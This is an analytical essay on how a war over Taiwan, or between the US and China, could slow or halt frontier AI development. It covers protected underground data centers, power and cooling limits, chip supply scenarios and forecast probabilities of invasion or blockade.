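In 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published draft recommendations for protecting the computing inside AI data centers, for both training and inference, and took comments until September 25. Private companies would not have to follow them, though agencies may later write them into contracts, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. RAND thinks builders could use proven technology for its own design, but in August it was still urging them to start on detailed plans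 and prototypes.

Projects on government land are much bigger, but they are mostly commercial. UA.News' *US announces $100 billion AI energy hub in Kentucky* reports that the Paducah data center would have 1.8 gigawatts and its own gas power, and would open in phases through 2032. The Energy Department announced a similar project in Ohio in March 2026. Pounds' *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* reports that the department also asked companies for proposals at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but is not accepting them for now.

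The Pentagon is offering developers land beside its bases for data centers. Under the Army's 50-year leases, developers take all the financial risk and can sell spare computing power to the public, according to KXXV's *Military use and development of data centers*. Electricity will probably limit these projects more than land will. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* examines 12 Pentagon sites and 17 Energy Department sites, nearly all of which would need major new power supplies to run a gigawatt data center. At that scale, the energy infrastructure would cost about as much as the data center.

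The government also has classified clouds, which companies such as Amazon and Microsoft run for it on separate networks. The current capacity of these clouds is secret. In November 2025, Amazon said it would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing for government customers, but some of that will go to a cloud for unclassified work.

| Project | Capacity | Status | Intended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 GW | Developer chosen in July 2026 | AI and scientific computing |
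| Army bases | Not published | Pentagon has asked for proposals | Commercial and military computing |
| Amazon's government clouds | Nearly 1.3 GW to be added | Construction planned to start in 2026 | Adapting and running models, scientific computing |
| Solstice, at Argonne National Laboratory | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | Announced in October 2025 | Training and running models for open science |
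| El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | About 30 MW | Running | Nuclear weapons simulations |

Solstice is the clearest example of a government machine meant for training. It would have roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents, about a sixth of what Colossus 2 has now. El Capitan, which already does classified work, has about 44,000 chips that each roughly match an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic.

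No published plan for these projects describes a building designed to survive bombing. The American government seems more worried about theft and electricity supply than about bombing, which makes sense for a country so far from its enemies.

### Underground sites in China and elsewhere

China's best-known underground data center belongs to Tencent, which opened it in 2018 in tunnels under a hill in Guizhou province. The tunnels cover about 30,000 square meters, and Tencent planned for 300,000 servers across the whole site. Tencent built it mainly to store data and run internet services, and has not said how many AI chips it holds. China's military may have protected AI computing, but the government publishes nothing that would let outsiders estimate how much.

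In Norway, the Lefdal data center occupies a former mine beside a fjord, which supplies cold water for cooling. Its owners designed it for up to 200 megawatts. The mine houses Norway's national supercomputer, Olivia, which researchers use partly for AI. Olivia has 304 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and Colossus 2 has nearly 5,000 times as much compute.

Oracle opened a data center in Jerusalem in 2021 that goes nine floors underground and can withstand rocket attacks. It serves ordinary cloud customers. Sites like this one show that companies can run data centers underground for years, but none is known to have trained a frontier model.

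### The limits of underground computing

Space is less of a problem than it used to be, because each rack of AI chips now holds more computing power. One of Nvidia's 72-chip racks draws about 130 kilowatts, so a site with 50 megawatts of IT power could run about 385 of them. At five square meters each, including aisles, they would take up less than 2,000 square meters. The power and cooling equipment would need more room than that, but Tencent's tunnels could probably hold both the racks and the equipment.

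Heat is harder to deal with, since nearly all of those 50 megawatts turn into heat. Rock conducts heat slowly. If the rock ten meters behind a tunnel wall were 20°C cooler than the wall, each square meter would carry away only about 6 watts, and the site would need 8 square kilometers of wall. Engineers therefore have to bring the heat out with water or air. Water that warms by 10°C absorbs 42 million joules per cubic meter, so the flow would have to be

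$$\frac{50 \text{ million joules per second}}{42 \text{ million joules per cubic meter}} \approx 1.2 \text{ cubic meters per second}$$

A one-gigawatt site would need 24 cubic meters of cooling water per second, as much as a small river carries. A Norwegian fjord can supply that. In a desert, the operator would have to recirculate the water and release the heat through large coolers on the surface.

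A tunnel protects the chips better than it protects the site's ability to keep working, because power also comes from outside. A site that lost its grid connection could run on diesel generators, but generating 50 megawatts would take roughly 300,000 liters of fuel a day. The generators would also need fresh air and somewhere to release their exhaust.

Builders have published little about what large underground AI sites cost. An ordinary 50-megawatt data center in North America would cost about $650 million to build, at the $13 million per megawatt that Khaleej Times reports. Its chips and networks would cost about $1.75 billion, based on a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt site holds about $35 billion of Nvidia equipment. If going underground doubled the cost of the building, the total would rise 27%, from $2.4 billion to about $3.05 billion. A government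 could afford that for one site.

Time may be a bigger obstacle. Building a campus in new tunnels would probably take at least a year longer than building one on the surface, and in a year the record for compute at one site would more than triple if the present trend continued. Reusing a mine or bunker would avoid much of the digging, but few are near a large power supply.

### Fifty megawatts beside a gigawatt

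Suppose a government builds a protected site with 50 megawatts of IT power, and a company has a one-gigawatt campus with the same chips. The protected site has a twentieth of the campus's compute. At a doubling every seven months, that gap is worth

$$7 \times \log_2 20 \approx 30 \text{ months}$$

of growth. In other words, the protected site has about as much compute as the largest campus had 30 months earlier.

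This roughly matches the actual record. Fifty megawatts would provide about 59,000 H100-equivalents with the chips Colossus 2 uses. Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024 with 100,000, so 59,000 would have been a record that spring.

A protected site would fall further behind the biggest campuses in computing power if it could not get more electricity. Its owner could install newer chips, but so could everyone else, and the biggest campuses are also adding electricity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that one campus will have 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028.

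### What work a protected site could sustain

Preserving a model takes hardly any computing power. A government could store copies of every leading model in a vault, along with the code and data needed to continue training.

Running models in protected facilities is also realistic. A site with 59,000 H100-equivalents could serve around 70 million ordinary users at the rate OpenAI managed in 2025. Three such sites could meet the needs estimated earlier for the US Defense Department's staff.

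Researchers could still run experiments, but not many. If OpenAI still uses half its compute for research, it probably has around 3 million H100-equivalents for that purpose now, and the protected site would have about 2% as many. Strict security would also slow research. RAND says its design would have fixed software, limited connections and restricted access, which is fine for running a finished model but awkward for researchers who change their code every day. A government that wanted research to continue underground would have to accept a greater risk of theft or much slower work.

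A site of this size could train a large model, though not one at the frontier for long. An H100 performs about 2×10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations per second at its peak. If the chips averaged a third of that, repeating the Grok 4 run would take

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{59{,}000 \times (2 \times 10^{15}) \times \frac{1}{3}} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 5 \text{ months}$$

A training run five times as large, which is one year's growth on the past trend, would take two years. A government would need about 20 such sites working together to match each one-gigawatt campus. Those 20 sites would cost about $60 billion by the estimate above, which a superpower could afford, but none has announced such a program.

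One protected site would add almost nothing to frontier development if most ordinary data centers survived a war, but it would matter if nearly all of them were lost. By Gan's formula, research with 2% of the compute would go at about 14% of the normal pace, making three to four months' worth of progress in two years. That would be just enough to prevent a halt, provided the researchers also survived and the army didn't take all the chips to run existing models.

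## Four wars compared

A protected site would matter only in a war that ruined most ordinary data centers, and most plausible wars would ruin far fewer. The four wars below start in late 2026, when about 38 million H100-equivalents are running worldwide, including 27 million in the United States and around 3 million in China. The losses in each war are assumptions, not forecasts. The shorter delay in each range comes from Gan's formula, in which research can continue at a good pace on a fixed set of chips. The longer delay comes from the equations of Whitfill and colleagues, in which progress depends much more on new chips.

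| War | Stock lost | Flow lost | Likely government response | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-long blockade of Taiwan | None | 15 months of deliveries | Ration chips and negotiate | 4 to 10 months when deliveries resume | Slowdown |
| Invasion that destroys the fabs | None | All for two years, half for two more | Direct chips to the army, to research or to both | 9 to 18 months after two years, 2 to 3 years after four | Severe slowdown |
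| US-China war with conventional strikes on both homelands | Half on each side | All for at least two years | State control and secrecy | 12 to 24 months after two years | Severe slowdown with relocation, possibly a halt |
| Nuclear exchange | Almost none to nearly all | All, perhaps for decades | Food, fuel and public order first | Years to decades if it reaches the homelands | Halt, unless it stays far from them |

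### A year-long blockade

*Blockade*, from the Australian defense think tank ASPI, distinguishes a blockade from a quarantine. In a quarantine, China would stop only ships it suspected of carrying contraband, so chips might keep leaving by air. A blockade would stop all shipping and flights. Encircling Taiwan, the first step, took China's navy four days in its 2022 exercises and 24 hours in 2024.

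Suppose a complete blockade lasts 12 months. The chips already outside Taiwan, waiting for final assembly, would be enough to cover about the first two months. After the blockade, the fabs might need five months to restart, which makes 15 months without normal deliveries. The five months are a guess. Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, took about six weeks to get back to normal after a 2021 winter storm cut its power for a few days, and Taiwan's fabs would have been idle for most of a year.

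Developers would be 4 to 10 months behind when deliveries resumed. The delay would then grow toward 15 months, because they would still have fewer chips than they would have had in peacetime. Moving chips from serving customers to research could shorten the delay by several months.

A government that expected the blockade to end would have little reason to take over the developers. It would probably ration new chips and bargain with Beijing. AI development would slow but not come close to halting, since every installed chip would still work. This conclusion depends mostly on the blockade being complete and the fabs surviving it. If chips could leave and materials could enter, AI development would hardly slow.

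### An invasion that destroys the fabs

An invasion might be over quickly. American officials believe China has learned from the wars in Ukraine and Iran that it must move fast and avoid a long fight, according to *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. But the chip shortage would last for years after the fighting ended. In this case, no chips arrive for two years, and deliveries then run at half their prewar rate for two more.

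In a short war followed by a long shortage, commanders would want to use governments' chips to run existing models during the fighting. Afterwards, governments would have good reason to return the chips to researchers, because a better model could be useful for enough years to justify training it.

If they kept them, the outcome could be much worse. Let $s$ be the share of prewar research compute that is still doing research. In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, with the same values as before, the effective compute available for a new model after $t$ years without deliveries, compared with its prewar level, is

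$$s\,(1 + 1.19\,s\,t)$$

After two years this is above 1 only if $s$ is more than about 0.47. So if armies took and kept more than half of the researchers' chips, developers could not train a better model from scratch within two years, and development would be close to a halt. Gan's formula has no such threshold, so research continues with any number of chips.

Even on the pessimistic view, a major war is unlikely to halt frontier AI development, because an army could take the chips it needs from advertisers and cloud customers rather than from AI developers, who could keep improving the best prewar model.

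### Strikes on both homelands

Now suppose that the fabs are gone and that half the AI chips in each country stop working, some from bombing and others from power failures or cyberattacks. That is a lot of damage for a conventional war, and at the pace of bombing assumed earlier, it would take more than a year to inflict.

With $s$ at 0.5, Whitfill and colleagues' equations give less than a month of normal progress in two years, while Gan's formula gives about 12 months. The United States would still have surviving chips equivalent to 13.5 million H100s, more than twice what OpenAI probably has now. If Washington merged the leading developers and gave the combined project half of these chips, it would have at least twice as many for research as OpenAI has today. Whether AI development slowed or halted would therefore depend largely on political decisions.

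New chips would be even harder to get than after an invasion of Taiwan alone. The war could spread to South Korea and Japan, which supply memory and chemicals, and it would end American trade with China. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025), a report by a commission that advises Congress, finds that China makes about half of the world's printed circuit boards, on which manufacturers mount chips, and predicts that losing Chinese boards would shut down much of American electronics manufacturing. Processors from Arizona would be of little use without boards, although AI servers need far fewer of them than the rest of the industry and could be supplied first.

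A war over Taiwan would also disrupt transport, but perhaps not for long. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026), which oversees American intelligence agencies, expects Chinese cyberattacks on transport to cause "significant but recoverable" disruption if the United States fights for Taiwan.

Some frontier work would probably move out of the United States and China. Other countries hold roughly 8 million H100-equivalents, more than twice China's stock, and American companies own many of them. Within the United States and China, the work would be more likely to continue in secret under state control.

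### Who would gain

The case for the United States starts with its stock of computing power, about nine times China's. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* adds that Washington would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling, so China would lose its foreign supplies.

Chinese production also depends on foreign parts more than it seems to. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. About 430,000 of Huawei's chips use memory that it stockpiled or smuggled from abroad, and that supply is expected to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. It would use about two-thirds of the country's supply, so China as a whole might make 1.5 million.

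Huawei's chips are also harder to use. DeepSeek tried to train a model on them with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. In a war, it could not buy more Nvidia chips. Chinese companies would do better at running models than at training them, because running models depends heavily on memory speed. Measured by memory speed, Huawei's output in 2028 would be nearly three times as large.

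A war could favor China if its chip production continued while America's supply stopped. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* argues that the United States would be much more vulnerable if China became independent of Taiwan first. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* imagines China reaching roughly equal compute by cutting off America's supply. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* simulates such a race between the two fictional companies in *AI 2027* to find out whether and when the Chinese company would overtake the American one.

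A simpler calculation shows what the answer depends on. If $S$ is a country's surviving stock and $f$ is its yearly supply of new chips, China catches up after

$$T = \frac{S_{\text{US}} - S_{\text{China}}}{f_{\text{China}} - f_{\text{US}}} \text{ years}$$

| American stock | American supply per year | Chinese supply per year | Time until China catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 million | None | 1.5 million | 16 years |
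| 13.5 million | None | 1.5 million | 7 years |
| 27 million | None | 15 million | 19 months |
| 27 million | 3 million | 1.5 million | Never |

China keeps its 3 million in every row, so the second row describes a one-sided war. If China also lost half its stock, catching up would take eight years instead of seven. The supply of 15 million is about what Epoch AI thinks Huawei could make in 2030 if Chinese memory production grew very fast. The American supply of 3 million is less than half of what the first Arizona fab might provide if someone could package its chips.

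The two figures that matter most are how many chips the United States could package without Taiwan and how much high-bandwidth memory China could make by itself. On present evidence, the United States would keep its lead in compute for at least the first two or three years of any of these wars. That lead would be much less certain by 2030 if American packaging were still not working.

China could still gain compared with peacetime. The United States now adds far more compute every year than China, and losing Taiwan would largely end that. Stratechery argues that if the United States alone had AI good enough for an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to take TSMC "off of the board", which it could do with missiles and no invasion. This would badly hurt China's other industries. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor shocks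 as the American one.

A blockade might suit Beijing best, since it would leave room to bargain over export controls. If the United States and China struck each other's homelands, which country had the advantage in AI would depend on whether China's fabs survived. If they did, China would be the only one of the two still making AI chips in quantity. If American forces destroyed them, both countries would have to rely on the chips they already had, and the country with the larger stock would have the advantage.

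### A nuclear exchange

The term "limited nuclear war" covers very different events. If each side used a few weapons against ships or bases in the western Pacific, the data centers in both countries would survive, and compute losses would be similar to those in the conventional wars above. Many researchers would probably leave the big cities and investors would panic, but work could resume if the exchange ended there.

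A nuclear exchange that reached the homelands would be different, even if it was small by Cold War standards. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment studied several in *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979). In one, the Soviet Union fires ten missiles, each carrying several warheads, at American oil refineries, destroying nearly two-thirds of the country's refining capacity and killing about 5 million people. Most factories would still be standing, but the country would have to ration fuel for years.

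In the office's full-scale attack scenario, tens of millions of Americans die, possibly more than half the population. The survivors live on stored food, fuel and spare parts, and must restart production before these run out. If they fail, the economy keeps shrinking long after the attack.

Power failures would be one of the first problems. Blasts would damage the grid directly, and a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere would also produce an electromagnetic pulse that causes surges in long power lines. An American test in 1962 put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometers away. Specialists disagree about what such a pulse would do to a modern grid. A commission set up by Congress warned in 2008 of blackouts lasting months or longer. The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, concluded in 2019 that one such explosion could black out several states but would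 probably ruin few large transformers. Even if the institute is right, utilities recover from blackouts with fuel, crews and equipment from undamaged regions, and after a large exchange there might be none to spare.

The best-known studies of nuclear war came before modern chipmaking or concentrate on food and climate, so smaller disasters have to serve as a guide to what would happen to fabs. The 2011 earthquake in Japan stopped the chipmaker Renesas's main plant for nearly three months, even though customers and suppliers sent up to 2,500 people a day to help with repairs. Japan was still functioning, and Renesas could order parts from the rest of the world. After a nuclear war involving America's allies, a surviving fab in Arizona might have no Dutch company to service its lithography machines, no Japanese chemicals and no Korean memory. Rebuilding advanced chipmaking could then take decades.

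Famine could kill more people than the explosions. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Nature Food*, estimated that more than 5 billion people could starve after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight. These figures are disputed. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory modeled a regional nuclear exchange in 2018 and found that much less soot would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere for years.

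Even in a much milder famine, hardly any government would use diesel to train an AI model when farmers needed it to grow food. Running a 50-megawatt AI site on diesel takes about 300,000 liters a day, or 110 million a year. At 100 liters per hectare, a year's supply would let farmers work 1.1 million hectares. A poor harvest of 3 tonnes per hectare would then yield enough grain to feed roughly 13 million people for a year.

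Many chips and models would survive, since even a full-scale war wouldn't hit every data center, and copies of a model fit on a few disks. But frontier development would still halt, because it also needs reliable power, cooling, spare parts, networks and researchers who don't have to spend their time finding food. A government might find enough electricity to run an old model for a few hours a day, which would be very useful for planning repairs or treating the sick.

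The most likely exceptions would be countries that nobody attacked, perhaps in the Southern Hemisphere. Their data centers hold some AI chips, and anyone can copy the open Chinese models. But the best open models trail the best closed ones by about six months, so a team with only an open model would first have to close that gap, with a small fraction of the chips and no new ones arriving. A team with a copy of a leading closed model could start improving it sooner. A two-year halt would still be likely after a full exchange, and almost certain if the famine estimates are even roughly right.

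*AI takeoff and nuclear war* places more emphasis on later dangers. It argues that a nuclear war would set the world economy back a long way, but that most technological knowledge would survive and the surviving powers would be more hostile and in more of a hurry to build powerful AI. The argument appears in a footnote, with no evidence on how long rebuilding would take. The essay may well be right about the motives, but knowing how to make a chip is of limited use without the few thousand companies that supply the materials and machines, so the rush to build AI would probably begin many years after the war.

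### How likely a war over Taiwan is

Official assessments have recently moved the danger of a war over Taiwan from 2027 to 2028. In late 2025, the Pentagon believed China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027, according to Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). In March 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence judged that Chinese leaders did not "currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and had no fixed timetable for unification.

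The Reuters report published in The Straits Times on October 1, 2026, cites current and former American officials who consider an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely. They point to a purge that has left only two active members on China's seven-seat military commission, and to Beijing's hope that Taiwan's 2028 election will produce a friendlier government. They think the risk will rise if it doesn't. Il Giornale's *Navi da guerra, pontoni d’assalto e lo spettro dell’invasione* reports that Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, also spoke of 2028 in late November. UA.News' *US Army deploys forces over possible Taiwan invasion* reports that the commander of the US Army in the Pacific still uses 2027 as the deadline for his forces to be ready, though he isn't predicting an invasion by that date.

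Forecasting websites give probabilities. *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022), a question on Metaculus, had drawn 886 forecasters by mid-November 2025. Related questions on the site drew far fewer, with 90 for the blockade and 59 for control of the island. The Taiwan post quotes figures from Manifold, where people bet with play money. The post dates from when Xi Jinping was 72, so between June 2025 and June 2026.

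| Event | Site | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale invasion by 2026 | Metaculus | 0.4% |
| Full-scale invasion by 2028 | Metaculus | 10% |
| Full-scale blockade before 2030 | Metaculus | 40% |
| Full-scale blockade before 2035 | Metaculus | 70% |
| China controls at least half of Taiwan before 2030 | Metaculus | 13% |
| Invasion by the end of 2027 | Manifold | 22% |
| Invasion before 2030 | Manifold | 37% |

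The two sites' probabilities of an invasion in the next few years differ by about a factor of two. The Taiwan post called Manifold's 22% a bit high, and its writer had bet against it. All these forecasts predate the officials' comments in October, which would probably lower the figures for 2027.

None of them is the probability that war delays AI. China could invade and fail without much damage to the fabs, or call off a blockade after a week. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an invasion by 2030 has a 15% chance and would destroy the fabs 70% of the time, while a blockade without an invasion has a 30% chance and would last long enough to matter 20% of the time. Then the chance of a serious loss of chips is

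$$0.15 \times 0.70 + 0.30 \times 0.20 \approx 17\%$$

which is less than half of the 45% chance that one of the two events happens at all. The size of the delay would then depend on how governments used the chips they had left.

The harm also depends on when the invasion happens. The same invasion would do less harm to American AI in 2030 than in 2027 if packaging plants in Arizona were running by 2030, and an invasion in 2034 could not delay models that developers had finished in 2032. These questions cover only wars that involve Taiwan.
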